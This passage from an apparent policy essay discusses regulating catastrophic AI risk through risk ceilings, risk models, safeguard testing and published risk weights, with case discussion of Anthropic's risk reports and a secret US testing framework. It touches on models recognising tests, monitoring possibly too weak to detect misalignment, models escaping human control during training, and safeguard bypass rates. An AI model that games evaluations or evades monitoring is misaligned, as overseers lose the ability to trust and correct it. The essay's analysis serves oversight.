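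Mistakes in the estimates can be correlated too. If one developer underestimates its risk by a factor of 100, the true total is about 1 in 92,000. If all ten make the same mistake because they rely on the same faulty test, the total is 1 in 10,000. So a regulator has good reason to want developers to use different methods, even though a single standard test would be easier to administer.

Equal shares also ignore what each system is good for. Imagine one system that discovers drugs and another that writes advertisements.

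| | Drug system | Advertising system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares: risk | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 25 million |
| Equal shares: yearly benefit | $2 billion | $200 million | $2.2 billion |
| Unequal shares: risk | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 25 million |
| Unequal shares: yearly benefit | $3 billion | $150 million | $3.15 billion |

The unequal division brings in $950 million more a year at no extra risk. A regulator would rarely know these figures, so it might let developers trade their shares, as some governments do with pollution permits. The advertising company would then sell part of its share to the drug company. But a company that underestimates its own risk would appear to need much less than its full share. It would sell the surplus, and the buyer would use it to take real risks.

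Giving each system a share would also reward a company for selling one model as five products, so it would be safer to give shares to developers and let them divide their own. Campos and colleagues describe this internal division as a risk budget. For instance, a developer that wants its model to be very good at coding might allot more of its budget to cyberattack risk and less to other risks. The regulator should also reserve part of the ceiling for newcomers. Reserving a fifth would cut each system's share to 1 in 62.5 million.

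### From a probability to a test result

Showing with about 95% confidence that a system's yearly risk of catastrophe is no higher than 1 in 50 million would take 150 million system-years without one. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation instead break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. They work forward from a first failure to its consequences (an event tree) and backward from the accident to its possible causes (a fault tree).

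AI developers have less practice at this. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Here is an invented risk model for one system and one danger, a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The yearly chances are:

1. A group that wants to kill many people seeks the system's help: 1 in 100.
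2. The group gets past the safeguards: 1 in 100.
3. The system's help makes the difference between failing and producing a weapon: 1 in 100.
4. The group uses the weapon and kills at least 1,000 people: 1 in 50.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 50 million, so the system just meets its limit if it poses no other danger. The developer can't influence the first and last steps much. The second depends on how good the safeguards are, and the third on how capable the model is. Suppose biologists have devised a laboratory-skills test and estimated what each range of scores means for the third step.

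| Model's score on the test | Chance that its help makes the difference | Largest share of groups that may get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 40% to 60% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 60% to 80% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Above 80% | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |

Campos and colleagues call the measure of danger (here the test score) a key risk indicator and the measure of protection (here the share of groups that get through) a key control indicator. Once the government has set the tolerance, a threshold for either indicator determines the threshold for the other. In their fictional example, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Its developer would then need a certain level of security against model theft to keep the yearly chance of roughly $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

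The same table gives a capability threshold. If the best safeguards available stop only 99 groups in 100, no developer should release a model that scores above 60%. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds in this way for now, and say that US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate. Campos and colleagues expect that developers will mainly be able to adjust capability, because few safeguards exist against the worst dangers.

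These requirements depend on the guesses in the risk model. If a group is ten times more likely to seek help than the first step assumes, every row of the table needs safeguards ten times better. That is a good reason not to base capability thresholds on the risk model alone.

### Checking the safeguards

The requirements in the last column of the table are demanding. If 3,000 independent attempts to get past the safeguards all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1 in 1,000. For 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 attempts with no successes. An attempt here means everything that a determined group might do, which can include many requests. If a safeguard stops 999 requests out of 1,000, a group that tries 500 different requests still has about a 39% chance of getting at least one through. Testing alone could plausibly support the first two rows of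 the table, but probably not the last.

Developers also have to keep their safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors may well be less dangerous than strangers, but if filters stop 99.9% of the harmful requests they check and 1% of harmful requests bypass them, about 1.1% get through, 11 times the rate in the filters' tests. An inspector should measure the safeguard across all traffic, not only in the laboratory.

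A regulator could now write a rule specific enough that a violation would be clear. For example, the rule could bar the release of a model that scores between 60% and 80% until outside testers have failed in 3,000 realistic attempts to defeat its safeguards. Campos and colleagues would go further and require developers to halt development whenever they can't put the required safeguards in place, since a model might escape human control during training. They would have developers do most of the preparation before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date, and repeat the tests during training and after release.

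### Expert estimates are nowhere near the ceiling

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the best-organised attempt so far to get probabilities from experts. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would lead to catastrophe by late 2030.

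A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts considered one future in which governments and companies carried on as they were, and another in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | No new efforts | Pragmatic efforts |
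|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with the pragmatic efforts, the average estimate for each of the 24 risks was above 5%. Spread evenly over five years, 5% is about 1 in 100 a year, or 10,000 times the ceiling of 1 in a million. Limits for other hazards are also far below 1 in 100 a year.

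| Hazard | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 24 AI risks, with pragmatic efforts | Catastrophe as defined above | Estimate: more than about 1 in 100 |
| One British industrial site | 50 or more deaths | Limit: 1 in 5,000 |
| One US nuclear reactor | Damage to the core | Limit: 1 in 10,000 |
| One US aircraft in continuous flight | Failure that prevents a safe landing | Limit: about 1 in 114,000 |
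| One US nuclear reactor | Large release of radioactive material | Limit: 1 in a million |

The comparison is less damning than it looks, partly because the AI estimates cover the whole world, while each limit applies to one site, reactor or aircraft. If every US reactor were at its core-damage limit, the combined chance of core damage would also be about 1 in 100 a year, though core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. The definition of catastrophe is broad too. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. The risks that stayed above 10% included inequality and environmental harm, where a large financial loss is much easier to imagine than a million sudden deaths.

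Averages can also hide disagreement. If 95 experts out of 100 put a risk at 0.01% and the other five put it at 99%, the average is about 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. They also warn against combining the 24 risks, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70% if the risks were independent, but could be close to 12% if they mostly overlapped.

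They compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, 800 million deaths instead of a million, and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Even the lowest of these, spread over ten years, is ten times the ceiling. A regulator who accepted any of these estimates would have to conclude that the industry was already over the limit. A developer could fairly reply that the estimates are too rough to show that its own system exceeds the limit.

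### What a developer can show today

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed evidence about its own risks. According to The Next Web, its August 2026 report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claim.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to training meant to make models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Nonpublic examples also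 made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is an argument that the model is still in the top row of the table of test scores. It may well be right, but it gets weaker with every more capable model, and it offers little evidence that the safeguards would hold in the lower rows. "Low" also has no fixed value, so someone could call 1 in 1,000 low even though it is 50,000 times a system's share of the ceiling.

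Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

Better tests would help, but models can recognise them, a problem METR (2026) raised in March in a review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, surprisingly, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. A regulator can therefore use such a test to judge which of two models is safer, but not yet to estimate how often either will misbehave, which a probability limit requires. Anthropic has similarly warned that results can change with details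 such as how a test arranges its answer options, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

### Measuring risk from a moving baseline

Developers often prefer to talk about marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what already exists. This is a sensible way to judge a single release. If a model tells people nothing they couldn't find in a library, blocking it would protect nobody.

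A limit on the risk each new system adds would still let the total risk grow. Suppose the law allowed each new system to add at most 1 in 50 million to the existing yearly risk, and developers released 50 new systems a year. The added risk could reach the ceiling of 1 in a million in the first year. If the old systems stayed in use, then even with every developer following the rule, the total could reach 1 in 100,000 after ten years.

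The problem gets worse if developers can count their rivals' systems as part of the baseline, as some company frameworks have allowed. When ten companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make hardly any difference, even though withdrawing all ten would remove the danger.

A regulator can avoid this by fixing the baseline, for example at the help an attacker could get without any AI, and by counting the systems already in use against the ceiling. Developers should then report both the total and the marginal figure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's reports are supposed to be candid about absolute risk even where a model adds little to it, and that the company can change this policy whenever it likes.

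### Low estimates and how to discourage them

Understating a risk is easier, and harder to spot, when the estimate has many steps. If the honest estimate is 1 in 12 million, a developer can reach 1 in 50 million by lowering the figure at each of the four steps by 30%. No single change would look unreasonable, and the developer might not be aware of the bias.

Anthropic's public statements show how hard it is for outsiders to judge how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company told the public in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"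 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This doesn't show that Anthropic skewed the number. It thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and it raised its rating for misalignment in the same report. But readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the figure was to two. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low".

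The regulator could use government intelligence to set the values for the first and last steps itself and apply them to every company. The developer would estimate only the steps that depend on its model, and outsiders can test those estimates. If a developer predicted that 1 group in 1,000 would get past its safeguards and testers succeeded 1 time in 50, the regulator could multiply that developer's later estimates by 20 until its record improved.

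The testers need a legal right to the evidence, because companies currently decide whether to give them access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to assess the speed-up, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from what they published, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the evidence from the public, but a weak one for withholding it from a regulator.

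### When no estimate is credible

Suppose the credible estimates of a new system's risk run from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000, and its share of the ceiling is 1 in 50 million. The risk may be anywhere from 20 times below that share to 5,000 times above it. The regulator can't tell whether the system meets the limit, so the decision depends on what the law requires in case of doubt. With evidence as poor as today's, that rule will probably determine the outcome of more cases than the ceiling itself, so parliament should vote on both together.

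A government could require developers to prove that their systems are safe. Campos and colleagues think this will become necessary once models are clearly capable of causing great harm, because capability tests can then no longer rule out the risk. They wrote in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a way to give strong guarantees for large language models, and METR's October review suggests that this was still true in 2026. Requiring proof is therefore currently close to banning the most capable systems, and a government that requires it should acknowledge this.

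Using capability thresholds is less drastic. The regulator allows systems that score below a certain level on a test and requires specified safeguards for those above it, without asking for a total probability each time. This is roughly what Koessler and colleagues recommend until risk estimates improve. The thresholds still rest on a risk model full of guesses, so the regulator should set them with a margin. If testers might miss a fifth of what a model can do, a threshold of 60% should become 48%. The regulator should also revise the thresholds when the guesses change, or they will gradually replace the public limit.

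The regulator could also refuse outright. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he has argued publicly since June 2026 that the government should have the power to block model releases. But refusal would leave patients without any drugs the system might have discovered. And if it applied only to releases, the company could keep using the model internally, so the refusal would not reduce the danger that the model escapes human control.

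The choice between these options should depend mainly on whether people could undo the damage. Capability thresholds and a limited trial seem good enough where mistakes can be corrected, but where a single failure could kill millions of people, it makes more sense for doubt to count against the developer. A regulator that refuses approval because of such doubt should have to say what evidence would change its decision and review the case on a fixed date. If the review is late, the refusal should stand.

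## Publishing the choice so that it can be seen, contested and revised

A review date is of little use if reviewers can't see the number behind the decision. Swiss agencies used such a number for years without examining it closely, then paid for a study to find out what it included.

### How Switzerland examined its aversion factor

In *Aversion pour le risque*, Bohnenblust, Holthausen and Merz (2008) wrote that nobody had thoroughly examined the aversion factor that Swiss planners applied to large accidents. The three were consultants for the Federal Office for Civil Protection and PLANAT, the national platform for natural hazards.

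A 2007 inventory classed risk aversion as explicit if someone had set it as a number that others could follow and document, and as implicit if it influenced decisions without being visible. It plotted the explicit factors in use on two graphs with the same axes, one with three factors for natural hazards and the other with twelve for technical risks such as railways and tunnels. Readers could then compare how much weight two agencies gave to an accident that killed 100 people.

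Implicit aversion was much harder to find. They searched Swiss standards for tunnels and earthquakes and guidelines on flood protection, and found none that they could demonstrate or measure. They suspected that some was there but could not separate it from the many other considerations that had shaped the same requirements. Relying on AI standards carries a similar risk, because once a weight is built into a standard, even specialists may be unable to identify it.

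In 2008 they proposed new values. They split the old factor into three parts because planners had been using it for several purposes at once. The first part covers indirect damage, such as lost production, that grows faster than the death toll. The second covers uncertainty in the estimates, which is greater for rare events. The third is aversion in the strict sense, the extra importance that society gives to a large accident after allowing for the other two. The final column below shows the product of the three parts.

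| Deaths in one accident | Indirect damage | Doubt about the estimates | Aversion in the strict sense | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.15 | 3.2 | 27 |
| 100,000 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 50 |

Only the fourth column is a risk-aversion parameter as defined here. For 100 deaths, the combined factor is equivalent to an exponent of about 1.41, but strict aversion alone is equivalent to only about 1.13. Suppose a valley faces a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people, and officials value each death at 5 million francs. The expected loss is 50,000 francs a year. Strict aversion raises it to 90,000 francs, while the combined factor raises it to about 340,000. An agency that published only the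 combined figure would seem far more averse to catastrophe than it was, and nobody could tell which part to revise when better evidence became available.

Bohnenblust and colleagues thought that studies of real accidents could largely settle the part for indirect damage, but they saw no objective answer for strict aversion. They wrote that, in theory, a well-informed "surrogate public" representing the population should set it. That would have been a large undertaking, so the three consultants chose the values themselves.

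Their formula also required every factor to be at least 1, which ruled out catastrophe acceptance before anyone had asked the public. In the Swiss road survey from the same year, laypeople's choices implied an exponent below 1, which suggests that a surrogate public might have wanted that option.

They recommended that safety specialists and representatives of the public discuss the model together, and that agencies include it in their guidelines and training courses. Agencies were to study their experience with the proposed values before a wider group revisited the figures.

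The national risk analysis, which compares disasters from earthquakes to cyberattacks, is now less open about aversion than the 2008 study was. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis methodology* (2026) calls aversion to major events "a societal norm" that readers must take into account when interpreting the results, but its section on aversion gives no figure. Elsewhere it says that the "risk aversion factors used here" could have a crucial effect on the total damage, but its table of costs per unit of harm contains none. The office's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2020* (2020) has nearly the same wording, and adds that judging risks from a political or social point of view isn't part of the analysis.

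Analysts can reasonably leave that judgement to politicians. But readers who have to decide for themselves how averse to be will do so without writing it down, which makes the weight implicit again. Publishing a number once evidently isn't enough to keep it visible.

### What developers could disclose

In a 2024 article, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed that European AI standards require "ethical disclosure by default". The standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, but would not set acceptable levels of risk or unfairness. People with the legitimacy to decide those levels could then do so locally, and the company selling the system would have less room to decide for them.

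A hospital buying a diagnostic system, for instance, would learn how many cancers the system misses and how many false alarms it raises at each setting, and could then choose the setting. This works well where the people who receive the information are also accountable for the harm. If the harm is a catastrophe that would mostly kill outsiders, no single customer has the standing to accept that risk, and the disclosure should go to whoever sets the public limit.

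Public access to the standards also matters. European technical standards are usually behind a paywall, although the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing those that support EU law. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (December 2025) still warned that relying so heavily on standards could shift regulatory power to private actors.

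Disclosure at the time of sale soon goes out of date, because developers keep changing their systems. In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and co-authors proposed reward reports to deal with this. In a reward report, the designers of a system that learns by trial and reward write down what they want the system to maximise and why, what they assumed, and how they will tell whether it is working. They add an entry whenever they change any of this. If an engineer halved a penalty for dangerous actions, the report would show the old value, the new one and the reason.

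*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) discusses a dispute that shows what happens without such a record. The American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's facial recognition tool by comparing photos of members of Congress with arrest photos. The tool produced false matches, 40% of them for people of color. Amazon replied that the group had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a serious task. They were arguing about a number that any user could change. A public record of the recommended threshold, and of who was allowed to lower it, would have made that part of the dispute much shorter.

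It wouldn't have settled whether police should use the tool at all. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to give people ways to dissent throughout a system's design, training and deployment, and to keep track of that dissent.

### A one-page public record

A record of a risk weight should be short enough for a journalist or a member of parliament to read in a few minutes. This example, which is entirely invented, concerns a guardrail on an AI system that can reroute power across a national grid.

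| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the system may act at once or must wait for a human operator |
| Number | 1.2 |
| Form | Exponent on the number of deaths in one accident |
| Who chose it, under what power | Parliament, on 14 May 2027, under section 12 of the Automated Control Act, on the proposal of a citizens' panel |
| Estimates, from the grid agency | Acting at once saves six lives a year by shortening local power cuts. It adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a national blackout that kills 5,000 people |
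| Result | Weighted harm of 2.7 a year against a benefit of 6, so the guardrail lets the system act |
| Alternatives rejected | 1.0, because most of the panel thought 5,000 deaths at once worse than 5,000 separate deaths; 1.5, because the guardrail would then make the system wait, at a cost of six lives a year |
| Break-even values | The decision reverses if the weight is above 1.29, the yearly chance of a blackout is above 1 in 4,600, or the death toll is above 9,600 |
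| Dissent | Nine of the 40 panel members wanted 1.4, which would have reversed the decision. Three wanted 1.0, because the victims of small power cuts matter just as much |
| Information withheld | Ways to attack the grid. A parliamentary committee has read them, and the minister reconsiders the secrecy every year |
| Next review | Weight: May 2030. Estimates: every six months |

The estimates have their own row so that a critic can dispute them while accepting the weight, or the reverse. The break-even values show how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. The decision would stay the same if a blackout were twice as likely as the agency says, but would change if it were three times as likely. An error of less than a factor of two in the death toll would also change the decision, so that is where the agency should do more research.

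Officials will be tempted to leave the dissent row blank. In the Swiss risk analysis, experts write down individual estimates and then agree on one value. The Federal Office for Civil Protection uses the individual estimates only internally. Confidentiality probably helps people speak freely, but the office could publish the spread of the estimates without names, so that readers would know whether the experts had agreed or had merely settled on a middle value.

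Someone also has to check that the system uses the published number. An inspector should read the setting from the running software at unannounced times, because an engineer could change an exponent from 1.2 to 1.0 in seconds, with no visible effect until a blackout.

### Where a weight hides

A published exponent can be perfectly accurate and still not be the weight that decides the outcome, because other choices in the calculation can raise or lower it. An inspector can measure the overall effect without reading any code. The inspector enters the two Delft systems, the one that might kill one person and the one that might kill 100, which have the same expected deaths. If the method scores the larger accident 2.5 times as high, then

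implied weight = 1 + log(2.5) / log(100), or about 1.2

The inspector should repeat the test with much larger accidents, because a method can be catastrophe-averse at one size and catastrophe-accepting at another. In the Swiss risk analysis, for example, experts may give the number of deaths as a figure or pick a class, and the top class counts any toll above 10,000 as 17,000 deaths. If they picked that class for a disaster that killed a million people, the total would leave out more than 98% of the deaths. This is equivalent to applying an exponent of about 0.7 to the death toll. The people who drew up the classes probably weren't thinking about catastrophe acceptance, since few Swiss disasters could kill so many.

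If the published and the implied weights differ, these are the places to look.

| Place | How it changes the weight | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The Swiss method counts ten life-threatening injuries as one death | Convert each kind of harm into deaths and publish the rates |
| Size classes | The largest class has a fixed value | Make the accident ten times larger and see whether the harm rises at least tenfold |
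| Baseline | Harm that other systems could cause anyway drops out | Recalculate against a world without AI |
| Time horizon | Harm after the last year counts for nothing | Double the horizon |
| Discount rate | At 3% a year, 1,000 deaths a century from now count as 52; at 1%, as 370 | Recalculate at 0% |
| Choice of scenarios | The worst cases never enter the calculation | List the cases left out and add the largest |
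| Safety margins | Analysts use the pessimistic end of the range for some hazards only | Recalculate with central estimates for all of them |
| People counted | Deaths abroad drop out | Recalculate for the whole world |

A large change in the result doesn't prove that the original choice was wrong. The Federal Office for Civil Protection describes each hazard at three levels of intensity but evaluates only the middle one. It says extreme events could dominate the priorities without helping anyone plan for emergencies. This makes sense for deciding how many ambulances to buy, but a regulator who used the same method to set a limit on AI catastrophes would leave out the extreme events, which are most of what the limit is meant to cover.

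The same office is frank about another choice. For disasters that interrupt supplies, it gives essential goods such as drinking water a weight of 1, very important goods 0.1 and important goods 0.01. In a footnote, the office admits that there is "no scientific basis for the weighting" and that it adjusted the factors as it went along. Few agencies would admit this, but doing so lets critics see exactly which numbers are open to argument.

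### The US framework that nobody outside can read

Most rows of such a record would be blank for the US government's most important AI tests. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which developers could let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Around the same time, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of the models it tested, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

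The White House finished the framework by the start of August, then told the companies at a meeting that it would not release the text. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials at the same meeting promised a public event to promote the framework. According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to powerful models.

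CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that it had taken place. The public learned from an interview with Sam Altman that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, without legislation or outside oversight. Two weeks after the suit, the government handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework "very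 partly".

On 30 October the government refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The index covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself. Most of the other records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

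The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies to classified material. Yet The Next Web had reported in August that the government had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework. If that report was correct and the exemption was valid, officials must have classified at least part of the framework later.

Americans can't tell whether the thresholds are strict or lenient, and a future administration could change them without anyone outside noticing.

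The government has since asked more of the companies. At a meeting on 3 December, signatories of a separate AI accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The milestones the White House announced don't include a maximum level of risk for the auditors to check the companies against.

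### Objections to publishing

Some secrecy is justified. If a government published the questions it uses to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, it would give weapon-builders a list of what they need to know. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts this but argues that officials could withhold specific details and still publish the criteria and the definition of a covered model.

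The weight is among the safest things to publish, because knowing that the exponent is 1.2 doesn't help an attacker. If the grid agency kept its estimate of the chance of a blackout secret, outsiders could still combine the weight and the decision with the rest of the record to work out that the estimate was below 1 in 4,600 a year. An attacker would gain little from that. For a few risks, such as a known weakness that nobody has repaired, even a rough bound might reveal too much, and officials could delay publishing that part of the record until the weakness is repaired.

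Secrecy also makes it harder for a government to show that it decided honestly, even when it did. The Homeland Security Newswire article points out that people may suspect favouritism when the government approves a model and a grudge when it blocks one, as it did by using export controls against Anthropic's models.

Companies that can see the limit might shade their estimates to fit it, and keeping the American framework secret doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones. The people who can't see the limit are mostly smaller competitors and the researchers who might have caught the gaming.

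A public limit also makes it easier to detect developers who adjust their risk estimates to pass. If 15 out of 20 developers report estimates just under the limit, some of them have very likely adjusted theirs. The regulator should keep the test questions secret and change them often, since memorising the questions helps a cheat much more than knowing the limit does.

Another worry is that a number like 1.2 looks measured, when nobody could show that it is better than 1.25. The Swiss office has the same problem with damage estimates, so its diagrams show classes instead of exact values. A guardrail needs a single number, so the record has to contain one, but it can also give the range of the panel's answers, 1.0 to 1.4. In the grid example, raising the weight to 1.25 would increase the weighted harm from 2.7 to 4.2, which is still below the benefit of 6, so the decision would not change.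 Readers can see this from the break-even value.

Politicians' main objection will be that publishing the choice may infuriate the public. In the grid record, parliament explicitly accepts a chance of 5,000 deaths. An opponent could put that on a poster, and newspapers would put it on their front pages after a blackout. Governments do publish comparable figures. The Swiss office publicly values a life at 7.4 million francs, and NICE's threshold has been public for more than twenty years. But neither figure describes a single disaster, and it's hard to predict how voters would react to one that does.

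Fear of that reaction could lead a minister to set the limit at zero on paper and then allow exceptions, or to replace the number with a phrase like "appropriately managed". The best protection against this is to publish the deaths expected under each choice. The record also includes the six deaths a year that making the system wait would cause, and an opponent who wants it to wait should have to justify them. If voters have seen both figures and still want a stricter limit, parliament should set one.

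### Reviewing and changing the number

The Swiss office revises its risk analysis every five years, and each new version of the method lists what has changed. The 2025 edition explains that the value of a life rose to 7.4 million francs because newer studies supported a higher figure. It gives the previous value as 6.2 million, but the table in the 2020 edition says 6 million. The discrepancy hardly matters for floods, but it shows why old records should stay online with their dates, so that people can check past values instead of arguing about them.

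The agency can update its estimates every few months, but changing the weight that often would make it look like another technical setting, and developers couldn't plan around it. Reviewing the weight every three or four years seems about right. Some events should bring the review forward, such as a survey that finds a very different public attitude to risk, or a new estimate that moves the break-even weight past the one in force. In the second case, the existing rule already reverses the decision, and parliament should know that before the guardrail starts working differently.

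An accident should lead to an immediate review of the estimates, because it is evidence about how likely accidents are. But the aftermath is a bad time to choose a new weight, as the Chinese survey after Fukushima suggests, so the law could require parliament to wait six months before changing it permanently. A temporary tightening could apply in the meantime.

Officials shouldn't change the weight and the estimates in the same document. Suppose the grid agency found that a blackout was three times as likely as it had thought. At a weight of 1.2, the harm would rise to 8.2 and the system would have to wait. If the agency could announce a new weight of 1.1 at the same time, the harm would fall back to 3.5 and the system could carry on. Few readers would notice that a change in the weight, which is a value judgment, had offset the higher estimate of the risk.

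A new weight should also apply only to applications that arrive after the change. Otherwise a company whose product has just been rejected will lobby for a different weight, and a government that wants the product will be tempted to agree. Before parliament votes, the agency should recalculate its past decisions with the proposed weight and publish those that would have changed. Members would find it easier to debate the reversal of, say, one decision in fifty than a small change in the exponent.

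Anyone should be able to challenge the record between reviews. The agency should answer complaints that an estimate is wrong, giving its reasons by a set deadline. The inspector should take complaints that the running system doesn't match the record, and a court should be able to enforce the published weight. Judges shouldn't replace that weight with one they prefer, but they could cancel a change made without the required vote or consultation.

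Reviews tend to run late when nobody powerful is waiting for the result. To prevent this, the law could bar the agency from approving new systems once a review is a year late, which would give developers as much reason as anyone to make sure the review happens. The old weight should stay in force until parliament votes on it again, because companies might have no limit at all if it expired on its review date.
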